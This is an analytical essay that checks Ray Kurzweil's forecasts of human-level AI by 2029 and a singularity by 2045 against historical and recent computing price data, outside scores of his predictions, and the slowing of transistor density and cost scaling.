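AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil compares a flow with a stock. He counts the computing power that factories add in a year, when he should count all the machines in use. The mistake makes little difference, as AI Impacts also suspects. If computing power per dollar doubles every eight months and spending is constant, the machines built in the past year provide about two thirds of all the computing power ever built. Counting the older machines too would bring the date forward by only about five months.

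The choice of a billionfold threshold matters much more. AI Impacts can see it as an upper limit on how long a disruption might take, but finds no reason why parity in the early 2030s would not already transform society. With a trillion dollars of spending a year, Kurzweil's fitted curve gives parity in 2026, a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold in 2049. The price data gives no reason to prefer any of these thresholds. Kurzweil chose a billionfold by judging how much machine intelligence would amount to a profound change, and that judgement can move the date by about 20 years.

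In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calculated that underestimating the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and underestimating it a billionfold would delay it by about 21. With a constant doubling time of one year, the delays would be 10 and 30 years. His date is less sensitive than Moravec's to errors in estimating the brain's capacity only because he assumes that doubling times will keep shrinking.

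### Why 2029 is a separate prediction

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since his 1999 book. He means that a computer will pass the Turing test, which it does if judges who exchange text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. He has a bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than those of other versions of the test.

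The price chart explains only part of this date. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the trend to bring the price of a brain's computing power down to $1,000 by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialized chips and idle computers. He allowed roughly another decade for the software. He expected much of it to come from reverse engineering the brain, which meant working out how each region operates and writing programs that do the same. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans were growing about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. In his reply to Kelly, he expected researchers to understand the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

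The 2029 date therefore depends on how fast neuroscience advances, while 2045 depends on how much computing power the world produces. A machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 without the world's computers becoming a billion times as powerful as all human brains by 2045. Computers could also become that powerful without software to make them intelligent, in which case they would change little. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil shows the software developing fast in some sense, but does not measure how many years of work remain. A scanner whose resolution doubles every year produces more data, but Kurzweil needs a further argument to show that more data will lead to understanding.

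### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster computers would only run existing software faster, and that smarter software requires a scientific understanding of human thought that researchers had barely begun to acquire. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

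They expected the opposite because of what they called the "complexity brake". *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes their argument that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is especially hard because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". In Kurzweil's equations, this would mean that c₂ falls as knowledge grows instead of staying constant.

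Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects the brake with a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He asked how long it would take to work out every possible interaction in a system if the work sped up in line with Moore's law. For the two million neurons that the article attributes to the visual cortex, the answer was about ten million years. But if the brain consists of largely independent modules, researchers can study them separately and skip most of the combinations.

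Kurzweil replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay, had apparently not read the 2005 book and ignored its arguments. One of those arguments, which he had summarized for Kelly in 2006, starts from the size of the genome, which compresses to only about 30 to 100 million bytes. Because the brain grows from that information, Kurzweil concluded that its design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished organ.

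This is a good argument against the idea that every structure in the brain needs its own explanation, since the genome has no room for that many separate designs. But the design could still be hard to find. A short program can produce behaviour that takes years to understand, and an adult brain also contains everything its owner has learned.

AI developers have since made most of their progress in a way that neither side relied on, by training large neural networks on examples without first working out how the brain thinks. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), credits the recent surge to networks with many layers, which became practical once computing and training data were cheap enough. One advantage of the method, he writes, is that "it allows you to solve problems without understanding them". It therefore avoids the complexity brake, at least for these systems. But it also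 means that progress in brain scanning, which Kurzweil used to justify 2029, has had little effect on whether that date turns out to be right.

### The 2024 book

Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity is Nearer*, but he changed much of the calculation behind them. The price chart now begins in 1939 and shows price-performance doubling about every 16 months. He calls the line "roughly straight" on a logarithmic scale, whereas the 2005 forecast depended on a line that curves upwards.

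Kurzweil's new price figures are consistent with each other. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of the book, he says that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys half a trillion. He calls this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. The rounded figures give 71 quadrillion, but the average doubling time is about 18 months either way. A programmer who reviewed the book in *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) measured the chart and got 18.4 months. He notes that the last two points are for Google's TPUs, AI chips that customers can rent but not buy, so their prices had to be partly estimated.

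By these figures, growth since 2005 has been only slightly faster than the average since 1939, and much slower than Kurzweil forecast. His fitted curve implied a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the gain he now reports.

He also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed, from 10¹⁶ operations per second to 10¹⁴, according to the programmer's review. The new figure is defensible, since it matches Moravec's and was the low end of Kurzweil's own range in 2005. Without the change, his hardware forecast would have been well behind schedule. In 2023, $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a twentieth of a brain by the old estimate and five brains by the new one. On the 16-month trend, $1,000 first bought 10¹⁴ in about 2020, the year he had given in 2005 for matching the brain.

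The original argument for 2045 fails even with the lower brain estimate. At one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2045. A trillion dollars of spending would then add about 46,000 times the computing power of all human brains, at 10¹⁴ operations per second each. That multiple would not reach a billion until about 2064, or 2073 with the old brain estimate. Spending ten times as much would bring either date forward by about four years.

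But Kurzweil has also changed what the date refers to. He now uses "the singularity" to mean the point when people expand their own intelligence "millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. A million times 10¹⁴ is 10²⁰ operations per second, which would cost about $2,200 in 2045 if the 16-month trend continues, so the hardware for one person could be affordable by then. Kurzweil expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and link its outer layer to the cloud. We can't infer from the price of computing when engineers will be able to build these robots, though, and the reviewer suspects that people will never even double a brain's computing capacity this way.

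## Have computing prices and Kurzweil's predictions followed the curve?

Computing has become trillions of times cheaper since the nineteenth century, and nearly all of that fall came after 1945. But prices have not followed the curve that Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires. His fitted curve has the doubling time of price-performance shrinking steadily, from four years in 1900 to less than one today. The measured doubling time has gone up and down, and for the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 it was 1.7 years.

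### Measuring prices from the adding machine to the AI chip

The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series of computing prices and speeds, covering 253 devices, for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007). To compare machines as different as an adding machine and a laptop, he set one unit of computing power equal to a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they add, those from the Second World War until about 1975 by a formula that also covers memory and input, and later ones mostly by standard test programs.

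Linking such different measures could let errors build up, so Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The test put the machine at 470 billion times the speed of a person, compared with 410 billion on the index. His cost figures include interest, depreciation and running costs. After adjusting for inflation, a computation done by hand in 1850 cost about seven trillion times as much as one done in 2006.

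*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended his approach to 2022. It covered CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and GPUs, which are graphics chips that AI researchers adopted because they do many calculations at once. AI Impacts (2017) compared the launch prices and theoretical peak speeds of the most cost-effective GPUs between 2011 and 2017, and checked the trend against archived price lists from the benchmarking site Passmark. The research group Epoch AI estimated prices, speeds and sales for 24 AI chips, and divided the computing power sold in each quarter by the money spent on it.

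The table converts their results to ordinary yearly growth rates. The last column gives the doubling time on Kurzweil's fitted curve, taken at the middle of each period except the first.

| Period | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Nordhaus | 0.6% | over 100 | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 57% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
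| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 53% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 44% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 24% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 110% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 84% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2015, GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 39% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2011–2017, GPUs | AI Impacts | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 | 1.0 |
| 2015–2022, GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 21% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025, AI chips | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 | 0.9 |

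The curve fits worst before 1945. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, but Nordhaus found growth too small to distinguish from zero until a sharp break around 1944. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. The early data are poor, since Nordhaus had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) describes another dataset in which price-performance grew tenfold every 20 years before the 1940s, which is still only half as fast as Kurzweil's estimate.

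A smooth curve drawn through a slow period and then a fast one has to bend upwards. If the growth rate jumped just once, in the 1940s, the bend is no basis for forecasting later growth.

After 1945 the doubling time lengthened for four decades, fell below a year in the late 1980s, and then lengthened again. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) nevertheless described 110 years of "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth". His claim of yearly doubling was nearly right for the two decades before his 2005 book, when growth was the fastest on record.

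The slowdown starts later in some series. In one that AI Impacts reviewed, price-performance grew tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014, although the series seems to drop sharply in its last few years. For CPUs, Coyle and Hampton found growth of 57 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 percent over the next decade, and only 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. They link the first slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Their data come mainly from high-end servers, and chip shortages during the pandemic may have lowered the last figure.

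### What counts as an operation

Growth in AI chips looks faster partly because the chips do simpler arithmetic. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more precision. Scientific programs often use 64 bits and graphics programs 32, but neural networks work well with 16, 8 or sometimes 4. Circuits for short numbers are smaller and move less data, so designers can fit many more of them on a chip.

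AI Impacts found signs of this shift among GPUs. Their 32-bit price-performance, which matters for games, improved steadily, while their 64-bit price-performance did not improve in five years and even got worse. Chipmakers were probably sacrificing 64-bit performance to improve 32-bit performance.

AI chips also have specialised circuits that do little except multiply and add large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022, does about 82 trillion 32-bit operations a second in its general circuits and about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second in its specialised ones. Counting the 8-bit operations instead of the 32-bit ones makes the same card appear to deliver about eight times as many operations per dollar.

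Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. On that measure, the card's specialised circuits are only about twice as fast as its general ones, at roughly 5,300 trillion bit-operations a second against 2,600 trillion. The correction removes most of the effect of shorter numbers but still counts the full speedup from specialised circuits. That is reasonable for forecasting AI, but Epoch's 49 percent therefore does not continue Nordhaus's series, which rated recent machines on tasks from word processing to weather models.

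The 49 percent also comes from only three years of sales, and Epoch gives a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Between the first quarter and the last it rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 percent a year, which is less than the fitted 49 percent. But a longer comparison supports the higher rate, since Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, also 49 percent a year.

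These prices are for chips, not complete servers, and include Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch also uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch prices at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to sell near cost, buyers might get a one-time gain of about that size, equal to a little over two years of growth at 49 percent a year.

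### Kurzweil's formula against the prices of 2025

For 2025, Kurzweil's formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^(6 × 3.4^1.25 − 11), or about 5 × 10¹⁶, operations per second for $1,000. The exponent 1.25 is the number of centuries since 1900.

Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 8 gives 1.75 × 10¹¹ eight-bit operations per second per dollar, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000. The formula's result is therefore almost 300 times too high.

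The comparison is fair because it uses eight-bit arithmetic, and Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly do simple neural-network calculations after 2000. Consumer prices have risen by about two thirds since 2005, so the shortfall falls to about 170-fold in 2005 dollars. Without that adjustment, using the TPU v6e instead of the average chip reduces the factor to about 110. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full operation, the formula would still be 36 times too high.

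The shortfall is less dramatic when measured in years. According to the formula, computing should have reached its 2025 price-performance in 2017, so it is about eight years behind the curve and falling further behind. The curve now rises 2.2-fold a year and the measured trend 1.5-fold, so the gap in price-performance widens by nearly half every year.

Kurzweil's 2045 calculation needs $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second. Starting from 1.75 × 10¹⁴ in 2025, that takes another 39 doublings.

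| Growth per year from 2025 | Year in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 100% (doubling every year) | 2064 |
| 66% (top of Epoch's interval) | 2078 |
| 49% (Epoch's estimate) | 2093 |
| 36% (bottom of Epoch's interval) | 2113 |

To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, price-performance would have to grow almost fourfold every year for 20 years, doubling about every six months. Nordhaus found no decade with growth that fast. At a constant rate, even the fastest in the table, price-performance would not reach 10²⁶ by mid-century, so a mid-century date on Kurzweil's own terms requires the growth rate to start rising again and keep rising. If price-performance returned to his curve's growth rates with an eight-year delay, it would reach 10²⁶ around 2057.

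The formula in the 2005 book's appendix reaches 10¹⁷ operations per second for $1,000 in 2026, but the main text puts that level in the early 2030s. Starting from 2025 prices, computing power per dollar would reach it in 2041 if it grew 49 percent a year. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 2034, only slightly later than the main text predicts.

Defenders of the curve argue that the last few years show only the GPU slowing as it matures. They expect a new technology to return growth to the long-run trend, as transistors did when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. This could happen, but Nordhaus's series covers relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, and growth did not speed up with each change. A new technology might restore yearly doubling without producing the ever-shorter doubling times that Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045 requires.

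### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes Kurzweil easier to check than most futurists. Even so, scores of how accurate his predictions were vary widely.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised the most systematic checks of Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* reports that eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each starting from a different random list. Another group separately assessed the predictions through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every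 statement.

| Scored by | Target year | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil rated the remaining 12 percent as partially correct, while most of the volunteers' remaining answers were "cannot decide". An engineer who reviewed the records of several well-known futurists found that only 7 percent of Kurzweil's predictions listed on Wikipedia were accurate. A magazine-style article had cited the same list in support of Kurzweil's 86 percent figure.

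Much of the disagreement comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and marks that as correct because a few such products existed, some of them military. A reader who expected ordinary people to use these things would mark both predictions as false.

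Kurzweil is also lenient about dates. He counts 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because they were only a few years from coming true, and argues that he had predicted the decade rather than the exact year. This leniency may be fair for a forecast of social change, but it weakens his record as support for his main claim that exponential trends make timing predictable.

The number of predictions depends on how the scorer divides the text. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Under Armstrong's method this counts as two statements, and one volunteer marked the ambitious first one false and the obvious second one true, for a score of 50 percent. Many predictions also turn out true or false together, since a dozen statements about small, fast computers may all depend on one trend in chips.

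The outside scores are more credible than Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent, because two separate groups scored him far lower and he consistently read the wording of his predictions in his own favour. The volunteers could also be wrong, since they may not have known about products that already existed, and nine people recruited on internet forums are a small sample.

It is harder to say whether 42 percent is good, because nobody has measured what an informed person would have scored by making similar predictions in 1999. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance, because the predictions were specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Some of the successful predictions were easy, such as that an underclass would still exist, which the 2019 volunteers rated as his most accurate. It was more difficult to predict that near-unbreakable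 encryption would become widespread while databases tracked almost everything people did.

The fall from 42 percent to about 24 percent is more useful for judging 2045, since Armstrong used similar methods both times and the second set of predictions looked 20 years ahead instead of ten. The volunteers unanimously rejected five of the 2019 predictions, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional communication. Kurzweil had expected three-dimensional images to be routine in phone calls and artificial touch to be fully convincing. He also wrongly expected carbon nanotubes to be a common material for computer circuits. He did better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation, and on the wide use of neural networks.

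Some readers of the assessments suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but about a decade early. Events may instead take twice as long as he expects. The first correction would move his 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 to 2055, and the second would move it to 2085. The two will be easier to tell apart after 2029, because most of his predictions for 2019 should have come true by then if he is a decade early.

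### How the 2029 prediction stands

Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up much better than his price curve. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites it as an example of a forecast that can be checked without rewording. That is a little generous, because the result depends on how long the judges talk to the machine and how hard they try to expose it.

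By late 2026, AI models can pass as people in short text conversations, so by an easy version of the Turing test, Kurzweil's prediction has come true early. They also write complex software and solve research problems in mathematics. A long examination by expert judges is much harder, and Kurzweil's bet with Kapor uses strict rules. Even passing that would not show that a machine can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, since the models are still uneven and often do worse on open-ended work than on problems with checkable answers. Still, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is now plausible, which few people would have said in 1999.

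Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could still prove about right, even though the price curve he used to support it was wrong by two orders of magnitude. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a fiftieth of the computing power that he attributed to one brain in his 2005 book. AI developers made up for the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000 and by finding better algorithms.

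### Do forecasters put the event within their own lifetimes?

Critics have a psychological explanation for dates like 2029 and 2045. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that each predicted date fell at about the time the colleague would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after her and the writer Joel Garreau. He defined it as a tendency to predict that a hoped-for technology will arrive at the latest date the forecaster could still live to see.

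Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. For 55 of them, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60-year range plotted around the expected deaths, about 17 percent would have fallen in that ten-year window. The data therefore give little support to the law.

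However, the test used a strict version of the law. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years may well hope to benefit from it, but that forecast does not count as evidence for the law. The result rules out a strong tendency to choose the latest date at which the forecaster could still benefit, but it does not show that hope has no effect on forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. They reported that 34 percent of expert predictions and 39 percent of non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison was mistaken, because the spreadsheet column it relied on recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both an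 expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The test of the Maes-Garreau law did not use that column, so its result still stands, although its sample is smaller than it looks because some people appear more than once. In Armstrong's new analysis, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. People's choice of field could explain some of the difference, since someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on it.

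The forecasters behind the mid-century dates do not fit the law well either. Moravec, born in 1948, first predicted that a machine would match the brain by about 1986, when he would be 37, and later moved the date to about 2030. Vinge was born in 1944 and died in 2024, six years before the end of his window. Kurzweil, also born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He hopes to live to see both dates but has not pushed either back as he has aged.

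## Is Moore's law still running, and what limits it?

The mid-century forecasts assume that computing will keep getting cheaper, and for decades Moore's law accounted for much of the fall in cost. Whether it still holds depends on which trend the name refers to. Single processors stopped doubling in speed around 2005. The largest products still gain transistors at nearly the old pace, but mainly because manufacturers put more silicon into each one. Transistor density is still rising, but the leading manufacturer now takes about a decade to double it. The cost per transistor has almost stopped falling and is probably rising in the newest chips.

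### Why processors stopped getting faster

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrank. It ended because the way current dies away as a transistor switches off does not scale, an exception that Dennard and his colleagues had noted in 1974.

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through. At room temperature, this leakage falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops. That limit depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. In real chips of the early 2000s, a tenfold reduction took closer to 100 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts raised leakage about a hundredfold. The insulating layer under the gate was also only about 1.2 nanometres, or a few atoms, thick by then, and electrons were tunnelling through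 it.

Chipmakers therefore stopped lowering the voltage at about one volt. If they shrink a transistor by a factor κ at a fixed voltage and run it κ times faster, it uses as much power as before, but κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area. With κ at 1.4, heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. If the clock speed stays the same, it still rises by 40 percent.

Clock speeds rose more than 200-fold between 1985 and 2004, then stalled. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004. Twenty years later the fastest reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

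Chipmakers then put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Power rises roughly with the cube of clock speed, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. Two cores at 80 percent of the original speed and voltage use about the same power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02) and can do 1.6 times the work. But a program runs faster on more cores only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster.

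Specialised chips also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. The computer scientist John Hennessy gives older measurements in his Stanford slides, Hennessy (2026), *Hurdles on the road to AGI*. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a general-purpose processor spends 20 to 40 picojoules controlling each instruction. A chip designed to multiply large grids of numbers can spread that overhead over thousands of operations. Control circuits take up 30 percent of one Intel core and 2 percent of Google's second AI chip, the TPU v2.

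Specialisation explains much of the recent growth in the price-performance of AI chips, but designers can remove the same overhead only once. Hennessy thinks the first decade of specialised designs is nearly over and that designers have already made most of the easy gains.

### Transistor density in 2026

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, sells 3-nanometre (N3) and 2-nanometre (N2) chips. Its next generations are A16 and A14, where A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. The names stopped matching physical dimensions years ago, and no part of an N2 transistor measures two nanometres.

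TSMC's N2 process entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025, TechNode (2026) reported. TSMC says it fits about 15 percent more transistors per unit of area than N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre technology. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the chip and adds another 7 to 10 percent. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that A14 would be close to 20 percent denser than N2 and start volume production in 2028. TSMC (2025) had announced a gain of more than 20 percent a year earlier, but that figure was for logic circuits alone, while Wei's covers a whole chip, including its memory. TSMC (2026) describes A13, which follows in 2029, as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6 percent of the area.

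N3E reached volume production in late 2023. By 2028, a little under five years later, density will have risen 38 percent (1.15 × 1.2). Moore's law would have brought a fivefold gain over the same period. At the current rate, density doubles in about ten years.

Memory does the most to slow the shrinking of chips. Processors keep the data they are working on in cells of six transistors, and a cell loses its contents if its transistors are not closely matched. Random variation between transistors gets worse as they shrink. TSMC's memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre technology of 2020 and the later N3E. N2 improved on that by a little over 10 percent. Memory takes up 44 percent of the area of the TPU v2 chip, according to Hennessy. If everything else on such a chip doubled in density and the memory did not shrink, the chip would still take up 72 percent of its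 old area.

The most detailed public plan for the next decade comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops new processes with the large chipmakers. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the plan's two important dimensions, which are the spacing between neighbouring gates and the height of the standard cells that designers build circuits from. The gate spacing largely determines a cell's width. The table combines dimensions from that article with those in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

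| Generation | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold gain in 12 years is a doubling about every seven years, whereas doubling every two years would give a 64-fold gain. Tighter gate spacing contributes a factor of 1.23 to the 3.2, and the spacing hardly changes after 2030. Nearly all the rest comes from reducing the height of the cells, and much of that reduction depends on a kind of transistor that nobody mass-produces yet.

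These are targets, and imec has missed earlier ones. An older roadmap described by Bits&Chips scheduled the A2 generation for 2036. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* reported 2039 for the same generation and presented the plan as proof that Moore's law was still holding. The 2026 roadmap gives a date of about 2041.

### Stacked transistors and stacked chips

Logic circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which work in pairs. Today's chips place the two side by side. A stacked transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less of the surface. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking shrinks logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent. This is a large gain, but chipmakers can get it only once unless they learn to build third and fourth layers.

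Stacked transistors exist in laboratories. TSMC has shown a test circuit of about 1,000 of them, and imec made a working stacked transistor in 2024. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (2026) reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistor from the back of the wafer raised the share of lower transistors that survive manufacture from 45 to 85 percent. A commercial chip has tens of billions of transistors and needs practically all of them to work.

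IBM presented Nanostack, a 3D transistor platform that joins two wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made), in June 2026. Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, reports IBM's view that it makes at least another decade of scaling possible. Shilov (2026), in *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology*, gives IBM's figures of up to 50 percent more performance and 70 percent better energy efficiency than its own 2-nanometre technology.

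The expected date for stacked transistors has slipped too. In mid-2026 imec expected them in about 2033. By November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected commercial use in 2036, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

Chip stacking is a different technique that is already in use. Manufacturers finish the chips first, then bond them on top of each other or mount them close together in one package. Each chip can use the technology that suits it, so memory that no longer shrinks, for example, can go on an older, cheaper kind of chip. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area its printing machines can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory.

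Transistor counts have stayed close to Moore's law by combining chips in one package. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 had 208 billion, almost two doublings in four years. But the B200 consists of two chips that work as one, each with 104 billion transistors, which is about one doubling. The buyer pays for both chips, so larger packages make computers more powerful without making each transistor cheaper.

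### What a transistor costs

Moore's original argument was about cost. The cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so a denser generation of chips lowers that cost only if density rises faster than the wafer price.

TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports have put a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. If 60 large AI chips fit on a 3-nanometre wafer, 40 of them work, and each has 150 billion transistors, the wafer yields 6 trillion working transistors at $3.33 per billion. The 2-nanometre process fits 15 percent more transistors into the same area, which gives 6.9 trillion at $4.35 per billion, or 30 percent more per transistor. To match the 3-nanometre cost per transistor, the 2-nanometre wafer would have to cost no more than $23,000. The example assumes equal yields, which understates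 the cost of the newer process, since a larger share of chips usually fails in a process's first years.

Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, reaches a similar conclusion from a proprietary cost model. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. He says the exact costs are uncertain but is more confident about the direction: roughly flat up to N3E and rising after it. The analyst Dan Hutcheson had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, but in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) he argued that wafer cost per unit of area is now rising faster than density.

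Others date the end of the decline much earlier. In 2023 the Google engineer Milind Shah presented a chart in which the price of a fixed number of logic gates had not fallen since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2011. But in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann had found a slow decline after that point. They estimated that a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost $453 to buy from TSMC at 28 nanometres, $233 at 7 and $238 at 5. Even these more favourable estimates show a sharp slowdown, since the price had fallen more than fivefold in the seven years before 28 nanometres and only halved in the seven years after it.

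People who expect costs to keep falling can also point out that wafer prices include large margins. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so buyers paid about three times what production cost. Scarcity accounts for some of today's wafer prices, and each generation gets cheaper as yields improve and factories pay off their machines, so 2-nanometre transistors could well become cheaper than 3-nanometre ones are now. The rising cost of equipment is a stronger reason to doubt that costs will keep falling. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at N5 and $28 to $30 billion at N2, which is 75 to 88 percent more for chips that are about 50 percent denser.

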